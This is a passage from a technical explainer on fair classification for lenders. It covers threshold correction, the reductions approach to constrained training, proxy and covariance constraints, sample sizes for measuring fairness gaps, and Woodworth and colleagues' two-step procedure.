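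Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness has to be part of the training, and they propose constrained training followed by a correction. Their examples also allow simpler remedies. In the first, the lender could have kept the score, and in the second it could have allowed a richer model. It could even have left A out of the training data, since the best remaining rule copies X and is fair. But that works only because X is unrelated to A among people with the same outcome and no other feature stands in for A.

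### What the correction cannot undo

A derived predictor loses accuracy when the original model gives the same output to people with different chances of repaying and the best fair rule would treat them differently.

For yes-or-no outputs, Tang and Zhang prove that correcting labels is equivalent to constrained training with an extra restriction. Among people in one group with the same original label, those who would repay and those who would default must have the same average chance of approval. In the first example, everyone in group 1 has the label "yes". Copying X approves 80% of the repayers there and 20% of the defaulters, so the restriction rules it out. With the same loss and fairness constraint, correcting labels can therefore equal the best rule from constrained training but never beat it. Tang and Zhang add that the restriction does not generally apply when the lender corrects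 a score.

An output can lack the necessary information because someone reduced a score to labels, because the training loss rewarded only correct labels, or because the hypothesis class was too small. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies.

### Labels in place of scores

This cause is the easiest to detect. If the output takes only two values in each group, it is a label. Once the lender has the underlying score, it can compute two best fair rules, one from the labels and one from the score, and compare their accuracy on held-out data. The difference is the accuracy lost by using labels instead of the score.

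Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove a general result about this difference, assuming that each group's ROC curve is concave (it has no inward dips). Any solution that the lender can reach by randomly flipping labels puts each group at a point on or below its ROC curve. If the lender may also move the thresholds, it can shift both points left by the same distance δ, until one of them touches its curve. The true positive rates stay the same and both false positive rates fall by δ, so the fairness gap is unchanged and the error is lower.

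In the first example, approving a random 80% of all applicants gives both groups false and true positive rates of 0.8. Both ROC curves pass through (0.2, 0.8), so the shift is 0.6, and it leads exactly to the rule that copies X.

The assumption is mild, because randomising between two thresholds removes any dip in the curve. In Chai and colleagues' formula, δ is zero when one group's point already lies on its curve, so the new solution is not strictly better in every case, although they describe it that way. The lender in the introduction is such a case, so its accuracy under equalized odds is limited to 70% whether it starts from labels or from scores.

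Chai and colleagues also compared flipping labels with group-specific thresholds on test data, measuring the gap as the sum of the differences in the true and false positive rates. On records of criminal defendants, flipping gave 62.3% accuracy and a gap of 9.9 percentage points, while thresholds gave 63.6% and 2.2. On census income data, both were 82.1% accurate, but the gap was 10.8 points with flipping and 3.0 with thresholds. Thresholds also did better on both measures for a set of face photographs. These are averages of three runs, with a reported spread in accuracy of up to 1.3 points, so the evidence that thresholds give a smaller gap is much stronger than the evidence that they give higher accuracy.

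### Losses that do not lead to probabilities

Some models output a range of numbers that contain little more information than a label. What the numbers mean depends on the training loss. Under squared loss, with outcomes coded as −1 and 1, the ideal output f converts to the true probability of the positive outcome by the formula (f + 1)/2, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes. Logistic loss also allows a conversion, but the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not. Its ideal output is 1 if the probability is above one half and −1 if it is below, and *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) confirms that no function turns this output into a probability.

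In Woodworth and colleagues' first example, a model with the lowest possible hinge loss again copies A. After correction its hinge loss is 1, while a rule that copies X has a hinge loss of 0.4.

The hinge loss is designed for decisions at a threshold of one half, but a lender that needs thresholds of 0.83 and 0.17 needs a model whose output leads to the right decisions at those thresholds too. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a loss on probability estimates leads to the right decision at every threshold if and only if it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises its expected value.

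A loss can fail this condition without harming post-processing. For example, *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the focal loss is not strictly proper and that models trained with it can give probabilities that are too high or too low. But when there are only two outcomes, the ideal output still rises with the true probability, so people stay in the right order. The lender chooses its thresholds from held-out data, so it can choose ones that fit these outputs.

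To check a real model, the lender should find out which loss the developers used. For held-out applicants in each group, it can also plot the repayment rate against the model's output. If the outputs cluster around two values, or if the repayment rate jumps once and is flat elsewhere, the output is close to a label. Recalibrating it (replacing each output with the repayment rate observed at that output) will not help, because people with the same output still get the same new value. Retraining with logistic loss may help, even without a fairness constraint.

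### Models that are too simple

A restricted hypothesis class is harder to detect because the usual checks can miss it. In the second example, the sparse score is 0.9 for everyone in group 1, where 90% would repay, and 0.1 for everyone in group 0, where 10% would repay. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups but useless for equalized odds, because it doesn't distinguish between people in the same group.

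The relevant quantity is the grouping loss, the loss from giving the same estimate to many cases whose true probabilities differ (*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, 2024). It can be large even in calibrated models. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found this in image and language models, including the image classifier ConvNeXt, whose grouping loss was larger than its calibration loss.

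Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the lender can look for differences among people with the same score:

1. Take held-out applicants from one group whose scores lie in a narrow band.
2. Use half of them to find a split by features that separates repayers from defaulters, for instance with a small decision tree.
3. Compare the repayment rates of the resulting subgroups in the other half.

In group 1 of the example, splitting by X gives repayment rates of 97.3% and 69.2% among people who all have a score of 0.9. A clear difference like this shows that the score leaves out useful information. Finding no clear difference is less conclusive, because the estimate is only a lower bound and another split might reveal one.

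*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and Koyejo, 2025) divides the excess loss from decisions into a part due to miscalibration, which recalibration removes, and a part due to grouping loss, which requires further training. Both parts can be estimated from data, and in the paper's experiments on language tasks the estimates showed when further training was worthwhile.

A lender should be careful about applying such estimates to a fairness problem, because the excess cost depends on the threshold. In the example, the grouping loss is only about 0.015 out of a total squared loss of 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5 it adds no excess cost, because 0.973 and 0.692 are both above the threshold and the sparse model makes the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal score. But once the lender requires equalized odds, the same grouping loss reduces accuracy by thirty percentage points.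 The lender should therefore estimate the excess cost at the thresholds that a fair rule would use.

A more direct test is to train a richer model on the same data without a fairness constraint, adjust both models to the same tolerance, and compare their accuracy on held-out data. If the richer model is clearly more accurate, the original model class was too small. If it isn't, the lender has less reason to suspect the class, though a feature that neither model uses well could still matter. This test and the search for subgroups both need the applicants' features, so a lender that buys only finished scores would have to ask the vendor to run them.

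## Training a classifier under fairness constraints

Constrained training looks for the most accurate model whose fairness gap stays within the tolerance. For demographic parity, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write the problem as

minimise err(h) over all models h in the hypothesis class

subject to |Pr(h = 1 | A = a) − Pr(h = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

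err(h) is the share of wrong decisions, and h = 1 means approval. Equalized odds requires two such constraints per group, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default.

These constraints compare each group with the whole population, while the fairness gap compares the groups with each other. This affects the choice of ε. If two groups make up 30% and 70% of applicants and their approval rates differ by 0.02, the smaller group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.014 and the larger group's by 0.006. A lender that accepts a gap of 0.02 should therefore set ε to 0.014.

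The same form covers other requirements, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to requiring equal rates. It does not cover predictive parity, because that constraint would have to condition on the model's own decisions.

### Why the constraint is hard to train with

Most training procedures follow a gradient. They compute how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it. But a tiny change usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the approval rates stay the same. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of such a rate is zero almost everywhere, so the procedure has no direction to follow.

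The other obstacle is computational. Woodworth and colleagues consider linear models with hinge loss and require equalized odds only for the final yes-or-no decisions. They prove that in the worst case no fast algorithm finds a rule whose loss is within 1/8 of the best fair linear model's and whose gap is below 1/8, even if the rule can be randomised and nonlinear. The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each stating whether the sum of K zero-or-one variables is odd or even, and refuting it means certifying that no assignment satisfies nearly all of them. They state the theorem in terms of exponential time, but prove only that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

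The proof constructs a population of two groups, with a hard classification task in the smaller one. In that group, which is one sixteenth of the population, some linear rule is right more than 90% of the time, but under the same assumption no fast algorithm does clearly better than guessing. The larger group contains only two kinds of people, and an obvious rule has the same error rates there as the best linear rule has in the smaller group. Without a fairness requirement, a learner could do well on the larger group and guess on the smaller one. Equalized odds requires about the same accuracy on both, so a fast fair learner would also solve the hard task.

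Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is intractable in the worst case, even without fairness constraints. Practitioners usually minimise a convex loss instead, such as the hinge loss, for which standard solvers find the best weights. The theorem shows that this approach fails once the decisions have to be fair. Practical methods therefore either use a learner that is good but not provably optimal or replace the fairness constraint with an easier one.

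### The reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues take the first course. They reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs, so any learner that accepts a weight for each training example will do. The procedure for demographic parity is:

1. Give each constraint a multiplier, which is a price per unit of violation. Each group has two multipliers, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Together, all the multipliers may add up to at most a fixed limit B.
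2. Turn the multipliers into costs. A wrong decision costs 1, as before. Approving someone from group a costs an extra δₐ = λₐ/pₐ − Σλ, where pₐ is the group's share of the data, λₐ is its "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" multiplier, and Σλ adds up λ over all groups.
3. Relabel and reweight the training examples. Each person's label becomes the cheaper decision, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. Train a model on these data.
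4. Measure the new model's violations and update the multipliers. For each constraint k, add η · (violation − ε) to a running total θₖ, where η is a step size. Then set the multiplier to B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)). This exponentiated-gradient update raises the price of violated constraints relative to the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping every model. Consider the total of error and priced violations for the average of the models so far and the average of the multipliers. Stop when no other model would lower this total by more than a small number ν and no other multipliers would raise it by more than ν.
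6. To decide about an applicant, draw one of the models at random and apply it.

In the first round, all the running totals are zero, so each group's two multipliers cancel out and the learner trains the unconstrained model.

### One round for demographic parity

Suppose group 0 makes up 30% of applicants and group 1 makes up 70%. The model so far approves too many people in group 0, and the multipliers amount to a price of 0.06 on that group's excess. The extra cost of an approval is 0.06/0.3 − 0.06 = 0.14 in group 0 and 0 − 0.06 = −0.06 in group 1. The learner then receives these training examples:

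| Person | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 0.14 | 1 | approve | 0.86 |
| Group 0, would default | 1.14 | 0 | refuse | 1.14 |
| Group 1, would repay | −0.06 | 1 | approve | 1.06 |
| Group 1, would default | 0.94 | 0 | refuse | 0.94 |

The labels have not changed, and would change only if an extra cost rose above 1 or fell below -1. But defaulters now count for more than repayers in group 0 and for less than repayers in group 1.

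For a person whose true probability of repaying is s, approval has an expected loss of 1 − s + δ and refusal has an expected loss of s. Approval has the lower expected loss when s > (1 + δ)/2, so the threshold is 0.57 in group 0 and 0.47 in group 1. Constrained training therefore arrives at these group-specific thresholds if the hypothesis class can represent the true probabilities and the model takes the group as an input. Post-processing that maximizes accuracy plus t times the difference in approval rates, as in the earlier derivation for equal opportunity, gives exactly the same thresholds at t = 0.042. Retraining such a model under the constraint therefore has no advantage over post-processing it.

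Suppose the new model approves 54% of group 0 and 52% of group 1. The overall rate is 52.6%, so group 0 is still 0.014 above it. If ε is 0.01, this exceeds the allowed gap by 0.004, and the penalty on group 0's excess goes up again for the next round.

In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the procedure to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. They train with a weighted cross-entropy loss, where the weights depend on the group and on both the true and the predicted outcome. With two outcomes, their best fair rule also uses thresholds.

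### Restricted models and random mixtures

Retraining can do better than post-processing when the model class is restricted, as in the earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues. Suppose a model can use only one input, either the group A or the feature X. Copying A gives an error of 0.1 and an equalized-odds gap of 1, while copying X gives an error of 0.2 and a gap of 0. If training minimizes the error plus λ times the gap, the objective is 0.1 + λ for copying A and 0.2 for copying X, so training selects X once λ exceeds 0.1.

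The example also shows why the procedure returns a mixture of models. If the lender accepts a gap of 0.5, no single penalty produces a model with that gap, because the learner switches directly from a model with a gap of 1 to one with a gap of 0. Using each model for a random half of the applicants gives a gap of 0.5 and an error of 0.15, a combination that no single model in the class achieves.

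The objections to deciding by lottery apply here too, and every model also has to be stored. Cotter and colleagues reduce the number of models by solving a linear program that finds the most accurate mixture of the trained models within the tolerance. They prove that this mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints exactly at their limit. For demographic parity with groups of 30% and 70%, only the smaller group can be at its limit, so two models are enough. The program also tends to drop the unfair models from the first rounds, whereas the plain average keeps them.

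A lender that wants a single model can instead use grid search, training a model for each of a range of multipliers and choosing the one with the best balance of error and gap. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over one number, because the extra penalty in one group determines the extra penalty in the other. Equalized odds requires two. With four groups, demographic parity requires three and equalized odds six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

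### What the procedure guarantees

For demographic parity with k groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the procedure stops within 16B² · ln(2k + 1)/ν² rounds. On the training data, the mixture's error is then at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that meets the constraints, and no violation exceeds ε by more than (1 + 2ν)/B.

The bound on the number of rounds doesn't predict the actual running time, because the procedure checks its progress after each round and can stop much earlier. With two groups, B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 2.6 billion rounds to bring the error within 0.02 of the best and the violations within about 0.01 of the tolerance. The number of constraints has little effect on the bound, which grows only logarithmically with it.

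More seriously, the proof assumes that the learner always finds the best model for the weighted data. This is again intractable for linear models when the loss counts errors. Real learners minimise something like logistic loss instead, and may miss the best model. Cotter and colleagues extend the analysis to imperfect learners and show that if the learner always comes within ρ of the best possible total, the final mixture misses the optimum by an amount proportional to ρ. However, nobody can measure ρ for a neural network. For new applicants there is also sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups and richer model classes.

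### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on four data sets that were already standard.

| Data | People | Outcome to predict | Group attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | sex, or sex and race combined |
| Criminal defendants | 7,918 | reoffending | race |
| Law students | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | sex |

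They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on 75% of each data set, with ε between 0.001 and 0.1, and tested them on the rest. They compared these models with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues and two pre-processing methods, one that reweights the training examples and one that relabels some of them. Every method had access to the group attribute.

The reductions approach matched or beat all the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Most methods removed much of the fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, and the largest relative increase in error was on the Dutch census data. Post-processing left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes had higher error than a reductions model with an equally small gap. Grid search did slightly worse on some training sets but about equally well on the test data.

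The comparison put post-processing at some disadvantage. Post-processing always aimed for a gap of exactly zero, while the reductions approach could use any tolerance, and its correction came from the training examples instead of held-out data. Still, the reductions approach became standard. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of it in two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360.

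### Covariance in place of decisions

An older approach replaces the constraint with one that is easier to satisfy during training. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the signed distance d(x) between a person and the decision boundary. It is positive for people the model approves and negative for people it refuses. Training then minimises the usual loss subject to

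| (1/N) · Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) · d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

where N is the number of people and Ā is the average of A. The expression between the bars is the covariance between the group and the distance. For a linear model, the distance is a weighted sum of the features, so the constraint is linear in the weights and a standard solver finds the best model. The model does not need the group attribute when it decides.

With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their average distances. The constraint therefore equalises the averages, but the lender cares about the share of each group above zero. Suppose five people in group 0 have a distance of 1 and five have −1, while in group 1 one person has a distance of 9 and nine have −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model approves 50% of group 0 and 10% of group 1.

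The constraint can also rule out fair models. If the five approved people in group 0 had a distance of 3 instead of 1, and group 1 had five people at 1 and five at −1, the approval rates would be equal but the average distances would be 1 and 0. Zafar and colleagues write that equal approval rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough sample, which this example contradicts. They acknowledge that the link between the covariance and the ratio of approval rates is only empirical.

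*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent constraint in a different way and notes that it does not depend on the decision threshold. A lender could therefore change both approval rates by moving the threshold after training, without affecting the constraint.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a version for equalized odds that takes the covariance only over people the model misclassifies. According to *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020), this version replaces the yes-or-no decision with only the negative part of the score, whereas the first constraint uses the whole score. The equalized odds constraint is not convex, so training relies on a method for problems that mix convex and concave parts, which may stop at a suboptimal solution.

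Zafar and colleagues tested their method on census income data (45,222 people) and records of a bank's marketing campaign (41,188 people). Lowering c brought the groups' rates of positive decisions closer together, often with little loss of accuracy. But on the bank data, where the groups were customers aged 25 to 60 and all others, the method narrowed the gap only by giving fewer positive decisions to the group with the higher rate, a practice that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise as levelling down.

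Zafar and colleagues also give a formulation that can ensure nobody in the better-off group loses a positive decision. It minimises the covariance while limiting how much each person's loss may rise. The resulting models gave more positive decisions to both groups, but were less accurate at the same ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions.

### Penalties

A lender that uses a penalty instead of a constraint has to find the weight that produces the gap it wants, usually by trial and error. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints for this reason. A required true positive rate of 80% in one country means the same thing no matter how many other requirements there are, while the weights of several penalties can interact in unexpected ways.

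Constraints can also fail if their wording leaves a loophole. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps each group's false positive rate at 125% of the overall rate. Training can loosen this cap by raising the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues recommend a fixed margin in percentage points instead.

Most penalties also need a smooth substitute for the gap, and this substitute has the same weakness as the covariance. Zhang and colleagues attribute lower accuracy and less stable training to the difference between the substitute and the real gap.

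Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, found that training with a fairness penalty can produce a model even when another in the same class would be better for one group and no worse for the other. They trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data, with a penalty for giving similar people different outputs, and varied its weight from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.3. They then plotted each model's average loss for men against its average loss for women. As the weight changed, the models moved well away from the trade-off curve, where neither loss can be reduced without increasing the other.

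This differs from the trade-off curve between accuracy and the fairness gap. A model that minimises loss plus a penalty on differences between groups is always on that trade-off curve, since any model that improved one without worsening the other would have a lower total. But it can still be worse than necessary for both groups, because one way to reduce the penalty is to make the better-off group's results worse.

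Tanji and colleagues propose minimising a weighted sum of the group losses, choosing the weights that give the best value of the fairness measure. Under mild conditions, every model trained this way lies on the trade-off curve between the groups' losses. But the lender can reach only the fairness levels that occur on that curve, which may not include the one it needs. The guarantee also requires the same weight for everyone in a group. The reductions approach weights repayers and defaulters in the same group differently, so it does not offer this protection against levelling down.

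### Proxies for the model, true counts for the multipliers

Training large models such as neural networks requires gradients, so each constraint needs a smooth proxy. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) warns that the trained model may then satisfy the proxy constraints instead of the actual ones. Cotter and colleagues avoid this by using the proxy in only one of the two alternating steps. Updating the model requires a gradient, so this step uses a smooth upper bound on each violation. Updating the multipliers requires only the size of the violation, which the lender can calculate by counting the people the model approves in each group. If the actual gap is within the tolerance, the multiplier goes down even if the proxy exaggerates the gap, and the model has more freedom to fit the data.

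Cotter and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the multipliers. Because the players' aims are no longer exactly opposed, the usual kind of equilibrium is computationally hard to find, so they use a weaker kind that they prove is sufficient. The result is again a random mixture of models, with more weight on models from rounds in which the procedure emphasized accuracy more.

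The theorem guarantees that the mixture nearly satisfies the original constraints. Its error, however, is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best model that satisfies the proxy constraints. This can be a much weaker standard, and with a common choice of proxy it is no standard at all. The hinge function bounds the approval of a person with score f by max(0, 1 + f) and the refusal by max(0, 1 − f), where f can be any number and approval requires f ≥ 0. For demographic parity between two groups, the proxy constraint in one direction is

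average of max(0, 1 + f) in group 0 + average of max(0, 1 − f) in group 1 − 1 ≤ tolerance

and the other direction swaps the groups. For any f, the two hinge terms add up to at least 2. Adding the two constraints therefore gives at least 2 on the left and twice the tolerance on the right, so no model satisfies both unless the tolerance is 1 or more. The accuracy guarantee is then empty. The bound on the remaining violations may be useless as well, because it too depends on some model satisfying the proxy constraints with room to spare.

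Cotter and colleagues report that, even without a guarantee, the method can satisfy the constraints and be more accurate than using the proxy in both steps. But anyone who uses it should check each group's actual rates after training. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) describes a variant that updates the multipliers on separate validation data, so that the constraints are more likely to hold for new people.

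### Equalized correlations

Woodworth and colleagues respond to their own hardness theorem by replacing equalized odds with equalized correlations, the weaker criterion mentioned earlier. It requires only

Cov(R, A) · Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) · Cov(Y, A)

where R is the score. For a linear model both covariances involving R are linear in the weights, so the requirement is a single linear equation however many features there are. With any convex loss, a standard solver can then find the best model.

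The example with A and X shows the effect. Code all three variables as −1 or 1, so that A matches the outcome for 90% of people and X for 80%. The covariances with the outcome are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for X, and the covariance between A and X is 0.48. For a score w₁X + w₂A the equation becomes

0.48w₁ + w₂ = 0.48w₁ + 0.64w₂

which holds only if w₂ = 0. The model must ignore the group, and under squared loss the best remaining score is 0.6X.

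Correcting the unconstrained score afterwards gives the same result. In the correction for linear models mentioned earlier, the best score R* that meets the criterion follows from the best unconstrained score R̂ by

R* = R̂ − α · (A − R̂ · Cov(Y, A)/Var(Y))

with all variables centred at zero. The number α depends only on the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. In the example, the unconstrained score is 0.281X + 0.665A and α is 1.42. The formula multiplies the score by 2.14 and subtracts 1.42A, which leaves 0.6X. For this criterion, then, correcting the model after training costs nothing compared with constrained training.

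The result depends on equalized correlations being a weak criterion. If the features, the group and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, equalized correlations and equalized odds are equivalent for linear scores. A yes-or-no outcome such as repayment is never normally distributed, and the criterion then has the same weakness as the covariance proxy. Suppose the ten people in each group, whose distances from the decision boundary average zero, would all repay, and defaulters have the same scores in both groups. If the model approves five of the ten in one group and one of the ten in the other, the score satisfies equalized correlations even though the true positive rates are 0.5 and 0.1.

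## What held-out data can guarantee, and the two-step procedure

A lender sets its thresholds or multipliers from rates in a sample, and new applicants will differ from that sample. Their fairness gap can therefore differ from the gap measured in the sample. The size of the possible difference depends on the sample's size and on whether the lender also used the same sample to choose the model.

### How many people it takes to measure a gap

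Suppose a lender checks a finished rule on held-out data. The precision of a group's true positive rate depends on how many people in that group would repay, not on the size of the whole sample. The people who share both a group and an outcome form a cell. If two groups have true positive rates near 0.8 and m repayers each, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the rates is

1.96 · √(2 · 0.8 · 0.2 / m)

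With 500 repayers in each group, the margin is 0.05. The last column of the table assumes the smallest cell holds 5% of all records.

| Margin of error | Repayers needed in each group | Total records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 123 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 492 | 9,800 |
| 0.02 | 3,073 | 61,000 |
| 0.01 | 12,293 | 246,000 |

More data on the larger group reduces the margin only modestly. If group 0 has 5,000 repayers and group 1 still has 500, the margin falls from 0.050 to 0.037. In the introductory example, with 50 repayers in each group, the measured gap of 0.2 has a margin of 0.15.

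With 500 repayers per group, a rule with no true gap would show an average gap of 0.02, and a true gap of 0.05 would be distinguishable from chance only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the lender needs about 1,000 repayers per group. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates. With 500 people in each combination of group and outcome, being 95% sure of both comparisons at once widens the margin from 0.05 to about 0.057.

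Woodworth and colleagues give a bound that asks for far more data. Their test flags a rule if its measured equalized-odds gap exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test passes a rule with no gap and flags a rule with a gap of α or more, provided that the number of records n satisfies

n > 16 · ln(32/δ) / (α² · P)

where P is the share of the smallest cell. With α, δ and P all equal to 0.05, this comes to about 827,000 records, 84 times the 9,800 in the table.

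Part of the difference is real, because separating a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.05 with a cut-off halfway between them requires a margin of 0.025, which takes four times as many people. The remaining factor of 21 comes from the proof, which has to cover every possible rule and population. The proof assumes that the errors in the two groups' rates add up, although independent errors partly cancel (a factor of 2). It also allows for a cell with half the expected number of people, which almost never happens in a sample this large (another factor of 2). The rest comes from allowing for any true rate instead of 0.8, and from using a general inequality that is looser than the normal approximation. The bound gives a number of records that is always enough but can be more than necessary, so a lender planning an audit should use the ordinary calculation.

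The formula includes P because Woodworth and colleagues compare rates within cells. They considered comparing shares of the whole population, which would need less data but would let a rule mistreat a small cell and still meet the tolerance. If a group's repayers are 0.5% of the population, refusing all of them changes any such share by at most 0.005, well within a tolerance of 0.05.

### Why a gap closed in training reopens

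All of this applies to a rule the lender chose without looking at the held-out data. Constrained training chooses a model because its gap is small on the training data. Some models with a small gap there are fair, but others have one only by chance in that sample. The more models the procedure can choose from, the more of them look fair by chance.

Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which this is certain to cause trouble. The numbers here are one instance of it. The hypothesis class contains one fair model, which misclassifies 1.8% of the people in every cell, and a million unfair ones. Each unfair model refuses 1.8% of the repayers in group 1 and makes no other errors, and the models' errors are independent. The lender has 10,000 training records, including 500 repayers from group 1. An unfair model has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of making no errors on these 500 people, so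 about a hundred of the million have no errors, and therefore no gap, on the training data. The fair model has about 180 errors, so training picks one of the hundred, whose true gap is 1.8 percentage points.

In general, they prove that for some class of N models and some population, the true gap is at least 3 · ln((N − 1)/5) / (4nP) with probability at least one half. With a thousand unfair models instead of a million, this lower bound would be 0.8 points.

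Most hypothesis classes are infinite, so theorists measure their richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no decisions. For a linear model it is the number of features plus one. Let d be the VC dimension and α the tolerance in training. If α is large enough that chance alone would not rule out a truly fair model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model satisfies

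error ≤ error of the best fair model + C₁ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

gap ≤ α + C₂ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (nP))

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. (The main text of the paper leaves P out of the second bound, but the proof includes it.) The gap is harder to control than the error because it depends on the smallest cell, which contains only nP people.

The case that Woodworth and colleagues construct shows that the excess gap can grow with the richness of the class, and they take the case as a sign that the second bound depends on the right quantities. But the gap in that case shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the true excess may be much smaller than the bound.

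Experiments show that violations of a fairness constraint can grow sharply on new data when the model is large. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an image network, ResNet-18, to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with an equalized-odds constraint between men and women. They used the grid-search version of the reductions approach with a tolerance of 1%. The violation was 6.7% on the training data, already above the tolerance, and 20.3% on the test data. For logistic regression, the violation went from 6.8% in training to 6.7% in testing on census income data, and from 3.8% to 4.4% on the Dutch census data. So a lender with a simple model and tens of thousands of records may see little increase on new data, but one with a large network should expect an increase.

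A fairness constraint on the training data can also fail when the model is very flexible. A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly has almost equal error rates on those examples in every group, so the constraint has nothing to correct. The unfairness appears only when the network makes mistakes about new people.

### A correction with four numbers

A post-processed predictor is much less likely to look fair on the held-out data only by chance. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, a derived predictor consists of four probabilities, and every such predictor is a random mixture of 16 deterministic rules, whether the original model is a logistic regression or a network with millions of weights. The excess gap on new applicants is therefore at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ) / (nP)), which does not depend on d.

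This requires data not used in training. If the lender computes the correction from the training examples of an overfitted model, it sees nearly perfect rates in both groups and leaves the decisions almost unchanged.

But a correction can lose a lot of accuracy if the original model left out useful features, as in the earlier example of a classifier that copies the group. Constrained training avoids that loss but controls the gap less reliably. Woodworth and colleagues combine the two methods.

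### The two-step procedure

1. Split the labelled records at random into two parts. Woodworth and colleagues use halves, but the parts need not be equal.
2. On the first part, find the model with the lowest error among those whose equalized-odds gap is at most α. This tolerance should be loose.
3. Run the model on the second part, and record each person's output, group and outcome.
4. From these records, compute the derived predictor with the lowest error whose gap is within a second tolerance, by the same linear program as in ordinary post-processing.

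The first tolerance is loose so that chance does not exclude a fair model. The proof uses a tolerance of at least 2 · √(2 · ln(64/δ) / (nP)). With n = 20,000 records, a smallest cell of P = 5% and δ = 0.05, this is 0.24, which is too loose to be much use. The first half of the data has 500 people in that cell, and the ordinary margin of error for a group that size is about 0.05, a more sensible starting point.

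With tolerances of the right order, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the final rule satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best fair model + C₁ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (nP))

gap ≤ C₂ · √(ln(1/δ) / (nP))

The two-step procedure's bound on the gap does not depend on the VC dimension, d. For a linear model with 99 features, d is 100. With δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, which differ between the two bounds, the term for constrained training alone is √(103/3), or about 5.9, times as large as the term for the two-step procedure. Constrained training would need about 34 times as many records to make up for that factor.

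The richness of the class still matters, but it now affects accuracy. Step 2 may leave a gap that grows with d. Step 4 closes this gap and, by the earlier result, raises the error by at most the size of the gap. The increase is often smaller. In the worked example of a yes-or-no correction, closing a gap of 0.3 raised the average error by 0.06.

In the example of the classifier that copies the group, step 2 already produces the fair rule that copies X, so the correction changes nothing.

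Woodworth and colleagues call the procedure statistically optimal up to constants. It needs about as many records to reduce the gap to α as their test needs to detect a gap of that size. The lender can repeat the correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model.

No fast method is known for finding the most accurate fair model in step 2. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, replace that step with the reductions approach. Their guarantee has the same structure, in that the model class affects the bound on the error but not the bound on the gap. They tested the procedure with logistic regression on census income data in which some people's recorded sex was deliberately made wrong to protect privacy. The two-step rule had a smaller gap than a model from the reductions approach alone at every level of privacy, but it was less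 accurate. Part of the accuracy loss may come from splitting the data, because the comparison model used all the training data and the two-step model used only half.

The second step also requires the group attribute at decision time. A lender that cannot use the attribute at that point has to stop after the first step or control the gap in another way.

### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

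*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* splits the data within training itself, using one half to fit the model's weights and the other half to set the multipliers, which determine how heavily constraint violations are penalized.

The second half of the data can influence the final rule only through the multipliers, because the first half alone determines which model the learner returns for any given multipliers. There is one multiplier per constraint, however many weights the model has. With m constraints, the excess violation is at most of the order of √(m · ln(n)/n), which again does not depend on the VC dimension. Unlike the two-step procedure, the method works for constraints that a simple correction cannot enforce, and the final models do not need the group attribute as an input.

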